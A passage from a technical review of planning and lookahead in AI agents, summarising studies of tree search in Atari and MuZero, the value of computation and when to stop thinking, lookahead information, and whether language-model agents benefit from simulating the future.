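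They also limited the complexity of the policy in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. They trained a neural network to predict the craft's motion from 40,000 recorded episodes, then trained policies of different sizes inside this learned model. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real simulator. The horizon was the same throughout, so a planner can overfit at a fixed horizon if it has enough freedom in other ways, such as the size of its policy.

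### When tree search made Atari agents worse

A planner with a perfect model of the world can also run into the optimizer's curse if it relies on a learned estimate to value the positions where its search ends. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added tree search to agents already trained to play Atari games at a superhuman level. The agents used Rainbow, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the future score after each action. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a given depth in an exact copy of the game, added up the points, and used the network to value the final positions.

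In many games this lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest at a depth of one. Hallak and colleagues give an example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a falling ball. The agent was about to miss the ball and should have moved left. The network was well trained on the position after a move left and correctly gave it a low value. It had little training on the positions after the other moves and overrated them, so the agent moved right.

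The trained agent and its one-step search chose the same action in 18% of positions in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. The network's estimates were also less consistent for actions the trained agent wouldn't have taken, with an average error about 1.5 times as large in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite.

Search tends to favor unfamiliar actions when the estimates of their value have larger errors. Suppose a game has four actions and the search looks two steps ahead. Four of the 16 final positions follow the agent's usual first action, and 12 follow the others. Suppose also that all 16 are worth the same, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 after the usual action and 2 after the others. On average, the highest estimate is then too high by 1.0 in the first group and by 3.3 in the second. With 18 actions, as in Frostbite, the game in which search did the most damage, the gap grows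 from 2.2 to about 3.9.

Hallak and colleagues propose estimating this gap and subtracting it from the value of every action except the agent's usual one. They estimate the size of the errors by comparing the network's value for each action with the value after looking one step ahead, which the search calculates anyway. With this correction, the agent departs from its usual action only if another looks better by more than the noise would explain.

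With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth in all the reported games, and at a depth of four they were often more than double the original agent's. In Beam Rider they were about five times as high. In Asteroids, however, search without the correction did just as well. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the correction by a tuned constant, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

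Using search during training avoided the problem altogether, because it gives the network experience of the positions that the search reaches. After two days of training on the same hardware, agents that searched four steps ahead scored higher than agents that searched one step ahead in all five games listed. In Asteroids the score rose from 2,093 to 17,929. An extra step didn't always help, though, and in Video Pinball agents scored higher with three steps than with four.

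### How much depth MuZero needed

MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned a model of each game and searched in it, was among the strongest planning agents of its time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues removed parts of its search to find out what each contributed (*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. The scores below are medians across the tasks, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0% and the full system 100%.

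| Where MuZero searched more than one step ahead | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to calculate what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and also when playing after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came from what the network learned from it, and that learning rarely required deep search. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search during training to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search helped in Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and a task where a two-jointed arm must swing itself upright, but it hurt in Minipacman, a simplified maze game.

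These results may reflect the choice of tasks as much as the value of planning. After training, search helped a lot only in Go and on the swinging arm, and Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated reasoning. Most of their tasks were also close to deterministic, and the agent could observe nearly everything it needed to know.

The trained agents gained little from searching more than usual. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, which was 50 in most tasks. Replacing the learned model with the exact game raised scores by only about 2 points over the usual setting, so errors in the model were not the main limit. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the exact game also gave the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become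 dangerous again.

Hamrick and colleagues found the same weakness in leaf evaluation that Hallak and colleagues later found in the Atari agents. When they replaced MuZero's search with one that tried all actions evenly, performance collapsed, even with the exact game as its model. MuZero's own search mostly follows actions to which its trained policy gives high probability, which keeps it near positions the network can evaluate reliably.

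That protection was weaker in unfamiliar mazes. When agents trained on up to 100 Minipacman mazes played in new ones, search in the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and then performance fell sharply. With a perfect model of the game, search helped more, and performance began to decline only at 3,125 simulations, about 25 times as many. Errors in the network's values and policy still limited how much search was useful.

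## How can a bounded agent decide whether more thinking is worth its cost?

When MuZero searched its learned model in unfamiliar mazes, more than 125 simulations per move made it play worse. Even when extra search helps, it takes time, so an agent needs a way to decide when to stop. It can choose computations the way it chooses observations, by estimating how much each is likely to improve its decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to 1968, when Matheson applied the theory of information value to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess.

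Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a working method between 1988 and 1991. Their method is a form of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about what to reason about. As *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013) summarises it, the agent divides its thinking into small steps, repeatedly takes the step with the highest expected value, and stops when further computation has negative value.

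### What one more computation is worth

Let m(a) be the agent's present estimate of the value of option a, and m′(a) its estimate after one more computation. Before subtracting its cost, the computation is worth

E[maxₐ m′(a)] − maxₐ m(a),

where E is the average over the results the agent thinks it might get. *Search as Computation Allocation* proves that this is never negative. The proof is the same as Good's, with a computation in place of an observation.

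The same conditions therefore apply. The agent's estimates must be unbiased, it must be free to ignore the result of its thinking, and the situation must not change while it thinks. A driver who is still approaching the junction while deciding which way to turn doesn't meet the last condition.

Suppose option A is worth exactly 5. Option B is worth 4 plus two unknown terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each computation reveals one term and subtracts 0.1 from the agent's final payoff.

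| Plan | What the agent may find | Value before cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose now | A is worth 5, B is worth 4 on average | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reveal one term | B is worth 5 or 3 on average, never more than A | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Reveal both terms | B is worth 6 a quarter of the time | 5.25 | 5.05 |
| Reveal one, and the other only if the first is +1 | as above, with 1.5 computations on average | 5.25 | 5.10 |

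The first computation is worth nothing by itself because revealing either term can't make B better than A. An agent that values one computation at a time therefore chooses A immediately, however small the cost of computing. But if it already knew that the first term was +1, it would value the second computation at 0.5 and run it at any cost below that. The plan of revealing one term, then the other only if the first is +1, is worth following whenever a computation costs less than 1/6.

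### When to stop

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, so does the best possible policy, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon. Stopping is best if the rule favours it now and would still favour it after every possible series of further results. In the example, this condition justifies choosing A immediately when a computation costs more than 0.5. Stopping is also best when the cost is between 1/6 and 0.5, even though the condition isn't met.

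Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent should sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with even odds, and the agent can simulate it any number of times. Knowing the true rate would raise the agent's average chance of success from 50% to 58.3%, so that knowledge is worth 0.083.

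If each simulation reduces the agent's net payoff by 0.005, the best rule is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the two counts are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again two simulations later, so about one run in 650 reaches an eighteenth simulation. By then the simulations have reduced the payoff by 0.09, more than the knowledge was worth at the start. Continuing is still right whenever the counts are equal, because the agent can't recover that loss and faces the same choice as at the beginning.

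The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In this example, that limit is about 17.

### Choosing what to think about

The value of examining an option also depends on the other options available, so no fixed ranking of what to examine first is right in every case. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case. The agent can find out either value before choosing, and a third option has a known value. If the third option is worth 0, finding out the first value is worth 0.25 and finding out the second is worth nothing, because the agent would take the second option anyway. If the third option is worth 1, finding out the second value is worth more, at 0.375, because the agent can take the third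 option if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

Agents often choose computations by how much uncertainty each one removes, which is easier to calculate but can be a poor guide. *Search as Computation Allocation* proves that this criterion can favour a computation whose value is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one's. Suppose an agent must guess how a fair coin landed, losing 0.01 if wrong, and whether a machine is faulty, losing 1 if wrong. The machine has a 10% chance of being faulty. Looking at the coin provides a full bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005. Inspecting the machine provides less than half a bit but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, 20 times as much.

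The amount of information a computation provides limits how much it can improve the immediate decision. If the loss from a mistake is at most L, a computation that provides I nats of information about what determines the loss can improve that decision by at most L√(I/2). One bit is about 0.69 nats, so a computation that provides 0.02 bits can improve the decision by at most about 8% of L. An agent can use this limit to dismiss uninformative computations, but not to conclude that informative ones are valuable. The limit also excludes any value a computation might add by making later ones useful.

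UCT, the tree search that favours options with high averages and few visits, takes its rule from *bandit* problems. In those problems, every trial of an option earns that option's real payoff, so it makes sense to avoid options that look bad. But a simulated loss does no more harm than a simulated win. Hay and colleagues point out that UCT is therefore too reluctant to explore moves with low estimates, and that bandit methods have no rule for when to stop.

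Their alternative, the *blinkered* policy, considers any number of further computations but assumes they will all concern the same option. It solves the example with A and B because both unknown terms belong to B. In tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

The blinkered policy still misses the value of learning about two options together. Suppose one option is equally likely to be worth 3.5 or 6.5, and another is independently equally likely to be worth 1.5 or 4.5. Learning either value alone never changes the choice. Learning both is worth 0.25 on average, because a quarter of the time the first option turns out to be worth 3.5 and the second 4.5, so switching gains 1.

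Hay and colleagues also tried the approach in Go on a 9×9 board. They modified the Go program Pachi to choose its first simulated move by an estimate of information value and to use UCT for the moves after that. The modified program stopped searching when another simulation seemed to be worth too little, and it saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against the UCT version. The advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved ones added little. The researchers found the stopping threshold by trial and error because the value of one simulation in Go is unknown.

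Metareasoning is difficult in general because the exact value of a computation depends on everything the agent might usefully do afterwards, so calculating it is usually as hard as solving the original problem. Practical agents have to rely on estimates that are quick to compute, and the one-step rule is the quickest.

### Charging for every step

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that chooses a program to run and whose utility depends on both the program's answer and the resources the program uses. Suppose the agent is asked whether a large number is prime. It gets 10 points for a correct answer and 1 point for passing, and it loses 10 points if its program runs past a deadline. A program that is always right but always late scores 0, which is less than the score for passing. A program that finds the right answer in time for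 two-thirds of the numbers, and passes on the rest, scores 7 on average.

To compare programs in this way, the agent must be uncertain about mathematical facts. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Halpern and colleagues therefore let the agent assign probability to impossible states. For example, an agent that hasn't worked out whether 91 is prime gives some probability to a state in which it is prime, even though 91 is 7 × 13.

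This approach also explains how information can be valuable without changing any relevant belief. Suppose a safe contains a secret number and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so their value is zero under a standard calculation. But those digits would cut the time needed to try every combination, at one attempt per second, from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

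If each piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, an agent eventually does best to ignore the rest. Halpern and colleagues use this to show how sensible people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two people stop reading reports about a claim once they have read two more on one side than on the other. The first has already read one report in favour, and the second has read one against. Both then receive the same three reports, the first in favour and the next two against. The first person stops after one of these, convinced that the claim is true. The second reads all three and concludes that it is false.

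### Running out of time

A planner may also run out of budget in the middle of a search. When Sengupta's three-question planner was cut off at 4,096 simulated answers, it fell back on its one-question choice and so did worse than his two-question planner. The gap was small on the noisy CUBE-NM tasks but 38 percentage points on a noise-free version.

His remedy, called *iterative deepening*, was to complete the two-question search first and keep its choice as a fallback. Sengupta proves that an interruption at any time can then never make the planner discard a completed shallower decision. The extra work is small because each further question multiplies the size of the search. With ten yes-or-no questions, a two-question search takes roughly 400 simulated answers and a three-question search roughly 8,000, so doing the shallow one first adds about 5%.

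An unfinished search is poor evidence about what to do. Iterative deepening lets the planner ignore that evidence and keep its earlier choice, just as the agent in Good's proof can ignore a weak signal. With this option, the planner can't lose by its own estimates. The original planner didn't have the option because it had never made the two-question choice.

The order in which a capped search examines questions also matters. When the planner started with the questions that looked best two steps ahead, it left the context question until last, because it is worth little until the third step. When the planner ordered questions by how much they revealed about the hidden cause, it matched the full three-question search with half as much work. Between 8,192 and 16,384 simulated answers, the original planner did better than either version, but only because the context question happened to be first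 on its list.

### Seeing the future in advance

Some agents receive reliable information about what will happen, so they don't have to work it out. A driver may see which roads are clear, and a trader may know tomorrow's prices. Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, calls this *lookahead information* and distinguishes it from lookahead planning, in which the agent only draws conclusions from a model it already has. Lookahead information can't lower the best result an agent could achieve, because the agent can ignore it, but a bounded planner may not be able to use it well.

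Knowing rewards in advance can be very valuable to an agent. *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (Merlis, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) shows that this knowledge is worth most when the rewards are very large and very unlikely. Suppose an agent may open one of 1,000 doors, and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hiding a prize of 1,000. An agent that chooses blindly earns 1 on average. If it can see behind the doors first, it earns about 632 on average, because at least one door has a prize 63% of the time. If every door hid a prize of exactly 1, seeing behind them would be worth nothing, although the average reward per door would be the same.

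An agent that replans at every step can still fail to benefit. Suppose it must first choose between a hall with these 1,000 doors and a corridor with a single door that always yields 2, and it can see behind the doors only after it goes in. A standard planner works backwards from the doors. It values each door in the hall at 1, so it values the hall at 1 and takes the corridor. The hall is worth 632, because the agent will see where the prizes are before it picks a door.

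Giving long shots a higher value doesn't solve the problem. The planner would then choose a corridor with a single long-shot door, worth 1 on average, over a hall where every door is guaranteed to give 2. Merlis proves more generally that if a planner's estimate for a final position depends only on the time and the rewards available there, in some environment its result will be exponentially worse than the best possible one. The fault is in the estimates, and in each of these environments some replanning agent with better estimates achieves the best possible result.

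Using the forecast at fixed intervals can fail as badly. In another example, the agent takes one forced step and then enters a maze where it turns left or right 20 times. Each of the roughly one million exits has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a reward of 1. The agent can see 20 steps ahead, so if it looked at the entrance, it could see every exit and walk to one with a reward, if there was one. Its average reward would be more than 0.5. But if it looks from the starting point, the exits are one step out of view, and by the time it looks again it is deep inside the maze. Even with the best fixed interval, its average reward is at most 0.002.

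Merlis proposes letting the agent decide, in each situation, how many steps of the forecast to use before it looks again. In the maze, it would use one step at the start and all 20 at the entrance. The best policy of this kind is easy to compute, but it isn't always the best overall, because the agent ignores new information until it has used up the old. The method also assumes that forecasts are exact and that there are few enough situations to list.

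Finding the best policy can be intractable. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2025) study agents that know in advance where each sequence of actions would lead. With one step of look-ahead, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With two or more steps, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

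Planning with a forecast is difficult because the agent needs a plan for every forecast it might receive, whereas without one it needs to know only its present state. If there are ten states and two actions, the number of combinations of present state and forecast can reach 1,000 with one step of foresight, 10 million with two and 10⁶³ with five. Planning without the forecast remains easy, so an agent can always ignore the forecast and do as well as it would have without one. Pla and colleagues conclude that any replanning method fast enough to be practical must sometimes fall short of the best use of longer forecasts.

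### Planners that ration their reasoning

Some recent planners try to use computation only where it is likely to improve their decisions. In partially observed problems, much of the computation goes into preparing a response to every possible observation. With four actions and 100 possible observations, a two-step search has 160,000 branches, but only 16 if the planner ignores what it will observe. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) describes a tree search called VOIMCP that decides separately at each point whether to plan for observations or ignore them.

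VOIMCP includes two versions of every action, one that uses the next observation and one that ignores it. It chooses the version that ignores the observation unless the other is better by more than a set fraction, κ. For example, the carer in *Crying Baby* had an expected result of −8.56 if she listened at the door and −9.95 if she didn't. Ignoring the sound makes her result 16% worse, so she would listen if κ were 10% but not if it were 20%.

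Laouar and colleagues prove that the exact version of this rule loses at most κR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. With R = 1, γ = 0.95 and κ = 1%, the bound is 4, out of a best possible total of 20. In practice the loss may be much smaller, and the computation saved lets the planner search further ahead. VOIMCP had the highest average reward in three simulated tasks: tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging a moving opponent with noisy sensors. Each planner had between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision.

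In the rock task, a planner that ignored every future observation beat the standard one, which spread its simulations over so many observations that it couldn't look far ahead. A planner that gave extra credit for uncertain observations did worst in all three tasks, because many of those observations were irrelevant to the reward.

VOIMCP can fail when information is valuable but the search hasn't yet found the plans that use it. It may then keep choosing the versions of actions that discard observations, and so never explore those plans. Laouar and colleagues prove that the planner eventually finds the best policy if κ shrinks towards zero as the search continues, but that guarantee is little help with a few hundred simulations.

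A planner can also judge whether each observation is worth making. *Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that gather information by querying software tools. The agent scores each query by how much uncertainty it expects the query to remove, minus penalties for delay and network load. It stops when no query has a positive score.

In a simulated medical emergency, the agent had to identify one of five conditions while the patient's chances of survival fell. An agent that always chose the most informative query began with an MRI scan, which took 45 units of time, and finished after 114.5 units on average with the patient's condition at 57 out of 100. Di Gioia's agent began with a blood test that took 5 units and finished after 14.5 with the patient at 93. Most of the gain came from choosing faster tests. When the first agent kept using MRI scans but stopped once it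 was as certain as Di Gioia's agent usually was, the patient still finished at only 60.

The result shows that considering delay helps an agent, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent stops at the right time. Di Gioia designed the task so that both agents always reached the correct diagnosis. When he raised the penalties, the agent that considered delay stopped even sooner, the patient did better still, and accuracy stayed at 100%, so stopping too early never led to a wrong diagnosis. Looking one query further ahead made no difference either, because by then another query was never worth its delay. He leaves open how well the one-step rule works when decisions are less urgent.

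## Do language-model agents choose better when they simulate the future?

The planners in earlier sections compare actions by calculating what each would lead to. Most language-model agents instead write out their reasoning, take one action, read the result and repeat. The reasoning may mention later steps, but the agent doesn't have to predict and compare the results of several actions before choosing one.

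Suppose an agent must follow links in a database to find the country where a film's composer was born. The film's entry has links labelled "country" and "music by". An agent that picks the link that best matches the question may take "country", which leads to the place where the film was made. With explicit lookahead, the agent would predict where each link leads, score the results and use the scores to choose its first link. "Music by" would score higher because it leads to a person with a birthplace.

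Simulating the future takes more computation. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a simple version that uses a *world model*, which predicts what happens after an action. This version makes seven calls to a language model for each action taken: one to propose five possible actions, five to predict their results and one to choose between them. An ordinary agent makes one call per action. Each further step of lookahead multiplies the number of predictions.

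### Why good reasoning can still be short-sighted

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to greedy choice, because the agent scores each action and takes the highest-scoring one. They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. In their example, the agent scores action a above action b, but a leads to a dead end, while b leads to a reward of M one step later. The agent takes a and gets nothing, however large M is.

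Keeping more candidates doesn't help if the agent ranks them by the same scores. *Beam search* keeps the B best partial plans at each step. For any B, Wang and colleagues add B + 1 dead ends that all score higher than the good action, so the search discards the good action immediately. In both examples, an agent that simulates one step beyond each action finds the reward.

Any fixed amount of lookahead has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent adds up the rewards over the next k steps, ignores everything later and breaks ties with its short-sighted scores. Wang and colleagues give it a series of junctions where the right branch gives a reward of R on step k + 1 and the wrong branch gives none. Both branches total zero within k steps, so the agent falls back on its short-sighted scores and takes the wrong branch every time. Over a task of H steps it loses at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋, where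 the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, an agent that looks 3 steps ahead misses five rewards that it would have found by looking 4 steps ahead.

These proofs assume that the agent's scores can be wrong about the long run. If each score were the true value of everything that follows, picking the highest-scoring option would be optimal without any lookahead. The proofs therefore don't show how short-sighted real language models are.

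Wang and colleagues tested agents on questions answered by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. They built traps, links that look good immediately but lead away from the answer. Agents that chose one step at a time took a trap on their first move 55.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for beam search and 23.6% for a short lookahead. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods performed about equally well, so a wrong first move caused most of the damage.

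### How FLARE searches

Wang and colleagues' own method, FLARE, is a tree search that uses the UCT rule. A language model proposes a limited number of actions at each position, and the search follows them up to three steps ahead. The model then compares and scores the resulting paths, and the search averages these scores to choose the first action. The agent takes that action and replans.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three benchmarks, averaged over four models and two ways of building the agent.

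| Benchmark | One step at a time | Beam search | Short lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

FLARE improved on one-step choice with all four models tested (LLaMA 8B, LLaMA 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). On CWQ, with the weaker of the two agent designs, it raised LLaMA 8B's score from 46.9% to 58.1% and GPT-4o's from 58.2% to 73.6%. LLaMA 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o without it in five of six comparisons and fell 0.1 points short in the other.

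The conditions were very favourable to search. The graph is deterministic, the agent can check exactly where every link leads, and each question comes with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. Model error therefore could not build up as the search went deeper.

Wang and colleagues also tried FLARE in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that doesn't fully meet these conditions. ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and acting, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but ran no tree search, reached 77.4%. Training can apparently give a model most of the same benefit by making its ranking of next actions reflect later consequences.

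### Giving agents an exact simulator

FLARE's program decides when to simulate and combines the scores. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left both to the agent. They tested nine models that read both images and text on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment.

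| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

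Access to simulation lowered the success of six models, made no difference to one and slightly helped two. GPT-5's gains came from the frozen lake game, where its success rose from 77% to 89%, and Sokoban, where it rose from 6% to 14%. Some mistakes in both games can't be undone, so a preview is especially useful. But the reported percentages suggest that only 64 games of Sokoban were played, so GPT-5 may have won only about five more with simulation.

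An ideal agent would never expect to do worse for having the option to run an accurate simulation if simulating used up no resources. But these simulations may have used up turns. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action counts towards the same turn limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer turns left to act. This may also help explain why average success fell further in every task when they told the agents to simulate before each action.

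Qian and colleagues also classified the agents' failures with help from GPT-4o. Many agents repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress, and others misread the simulation results. Agents that made more simulation calls succeeded less often, though this may be partly because they made more calls on harder tasks.

Qian and colleagues gave the same models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and access to it changed no model's average accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible picture of it, which made the agent more confident in its mistake. They suggest that agents should simulate several possibilities and compare them, as FLARE makes its agent do.

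In response to these findings, *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a world model that also gives the agent an estimate of the present situation, which could help when the agent can't see everything that matters.

### Choosing how far to look

A learned simulator also makes mistakes, and these accumulate as it predicts further ahead. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the results of actions, using expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. Before choosing each real action, the agent decides how many steps to imagine and reads the imagined sequence. It imagines only one continuation, whereas FLARE scores several and compares them.

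To teach the agent how far to look ahead, Liu and colleagues labelled each step of expert demonstrations with a suitable depth. The label is the depth that makes the expert's action most likely, after a penalty for each imagined step. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 40% without imagining anything, 60% after imagining one step and 63% after three. If we subtract 0.1 per imagined step from the natural logarithm of the probability, the scores are −0.92, −0.61 and −0.76, so the label is one step. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the depth and the actions.

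When the agent always imagined the same number of steps ahead, its success in ALFWorld peaked at three steps, and its predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead it imagined. Agents that chose their own depth succeeded more often than agents with a fixed depth and used less computation. They also beat agents that picked a depth at random, so the advantage came from matching the depth to the situation and not merely from varying it. The agents that chose their own depth imagined further ahead in benchmarks with longer tasks.

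The overall gains are harder to attribute to lookahead. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the full method succeeded in 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks. Without reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 71.4%, only one more task out of 140 than an agent trained only to imitate the experts. The imitating agent had no reinforcement learning either, so some of the full method's advantage over it may come from that extra training.

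A version that left the agent itself untrained reached 41.4%, compared with 19.3% for ReAct. But its world model had learned from ALFWorld demonstrations, which gave the agent information about the environment that ReAct didn't have. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model with no training on these tasks, was a noticeably worse simulator. Knowledge of the particular environment therefore seems to matter more here than general ability.

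### How often to make a new plan

An agent can also plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write plans at different frequencies, from every step to never. The model played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched a network in which it could see only its surroundings. In both environments, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or not at all.

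Paglieri and colleagues define the benefit of planning as the expected value of following the new plan minus the value of continuing with the old one. They weigh this benefit against the extra text, any delay and the instability that comes from changing course too often. For example, an agent might walk halfway to one goal, switch to another and then turn back.

Replanning can hurt even before counting these costs, because the new plan replaces the old one whether or not it is better. Suppose the current plan is worth 6 and a new one is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. Replanning lowers the expected value to 5. If the agent could tell which plan was better and keep it, the expected value would rise to 7. The earlier proof that computation never hurts assumes the agent is free to ignore what it has just computed, but an agent that can't judge its own plans lacks that freedom.

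Agents can learn when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues first trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of play with plans written at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for plan length. The resulting agent improved with less experience than an equivalent agent trained without plans. With plans written by people, it also collected diamonds in Crafter, which it couldn't do on its own.

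In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models based on Qwen3 to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or just act. The models write their own predictions of what each planned action will lead to. Reinforcement learning made the plans 22.8% longer on average, but the models planned only 2 percentage points more often. The 30-billion-parameter version used 26% to 95% less reasoning text than competing agents of similar size.

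These figures show that training favoured longer plans, but not that the longer plans caused the better results. In the training examples, Deng and colleagues also limited web-browsing plans to two steps because the results of browsing are so uncertain.

### Training a model to predict

Models can learn to write forecasts without learning to predict accurately. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to describe what would probably happen next and estimate its chance of success before each action. When they fine-tuned a model on examples of such forecasts, it copied their form but often got the content wrong.

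They solved this by starting earlier in training. They took many recorded agent runs and inserted summaries of what happened later in each run, so that the model learned to predict the future from what came before. They then taught it to write forecasts in a fixed format and used reinforcement learning to improve them. The model earned a reward when the keywords in its forecast appeared later in the actual run. It also earned I − (q − I)² for its stated chance of success q, where I is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average of this second reward is highest when q matches the model's actual chance of success. A model that succeeds 70% of the time averages 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

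Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, using seven sets of questions that required search. Teaching the forecast format lowered the average score from 38.2 to 37.4 without the earlier stage, but raised it from 39.9 to 41.8 with it. The complete method scored 50.6, compared with 46.1 for ordinary training followed by reinforcement learning.

The evidence from mathematics problems was weaker. The format raised the score slightly even without the earlier stage, from 9.3 to 10.0, and the complete method beat ordinary training by only 1.5 points. These results come from one small model and two kinds of task, so they don't establish whether larger models need the same preparation.

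### The simulation, its use or the decision to call it

The main weakness of Qian and colleagues' agents was in using simulation results, including knowing when to stop simulating and act. The agents had an exact simulator for the four physical and game tasks, so inaccurate predictions can't explain their losses. Reluctance to call the simulator can't be the main explanation either, since Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and lost the most.

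Simulating the future helps a language-model agent less when the model has to predict what other people or agents will do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested plans for a multiplayer game, first in a language model's simulation and then in the real game engine. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, the simulation overestimated how well plans would do. Giving the agent more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain. As in planner overfitting, the agent tended to choose actions that the model had overrated. Choosing by simulation helped mainly when the model knew every player's move.

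An inexact simulator can still be useful. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of Atari games as computer programs, then compared them with other simulators using the same planning procedure. In the maze game Montezuma's Revenge, their simulator correctly predicted the character's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. An agent using it reached five of the eight goals the researchers had set. Dong and colleagues treat the link between accuracy and success only as a correlation, because the agents took different paths through the games.

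FLARE shows how much lookahead can help when the transitions are known and a fixed procedure uses the results. Deciding whether to simulate matters more when predictions are unreliable or each call is expensive, and the experiments with adaptive depth and planning frequency suggest that agents can learn to make that decision.

Newer models may also use simulators better. In Qian and colleagues' test, only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gained on average, and they gained only one and two percentage points. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, and neither their study nor Wang and colleagues' included any model released in 2026.

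## Does more context help a trained AI agent?

Simulated futures are only one thing that can lengthen a language-model agent's context. An ideal Bayesian agent works out what each piece of text implies for its decision, so text that implies nothing has no effect. A trained agent has no such step. Training sets how strongly each input affects its actions, and that influence persists afterwards, even where the input is misleading. Good's proof requires that an agent be free to ignore a signal, and a trained agent may lack that freedom because it can ignore an input only if it has learned to.

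In experiments, trained agents have tended to do worse when the extra context was padding or a record of failed attempts, and they have also done worse when context they still needed was removed.

### An imitator that watches the brake light

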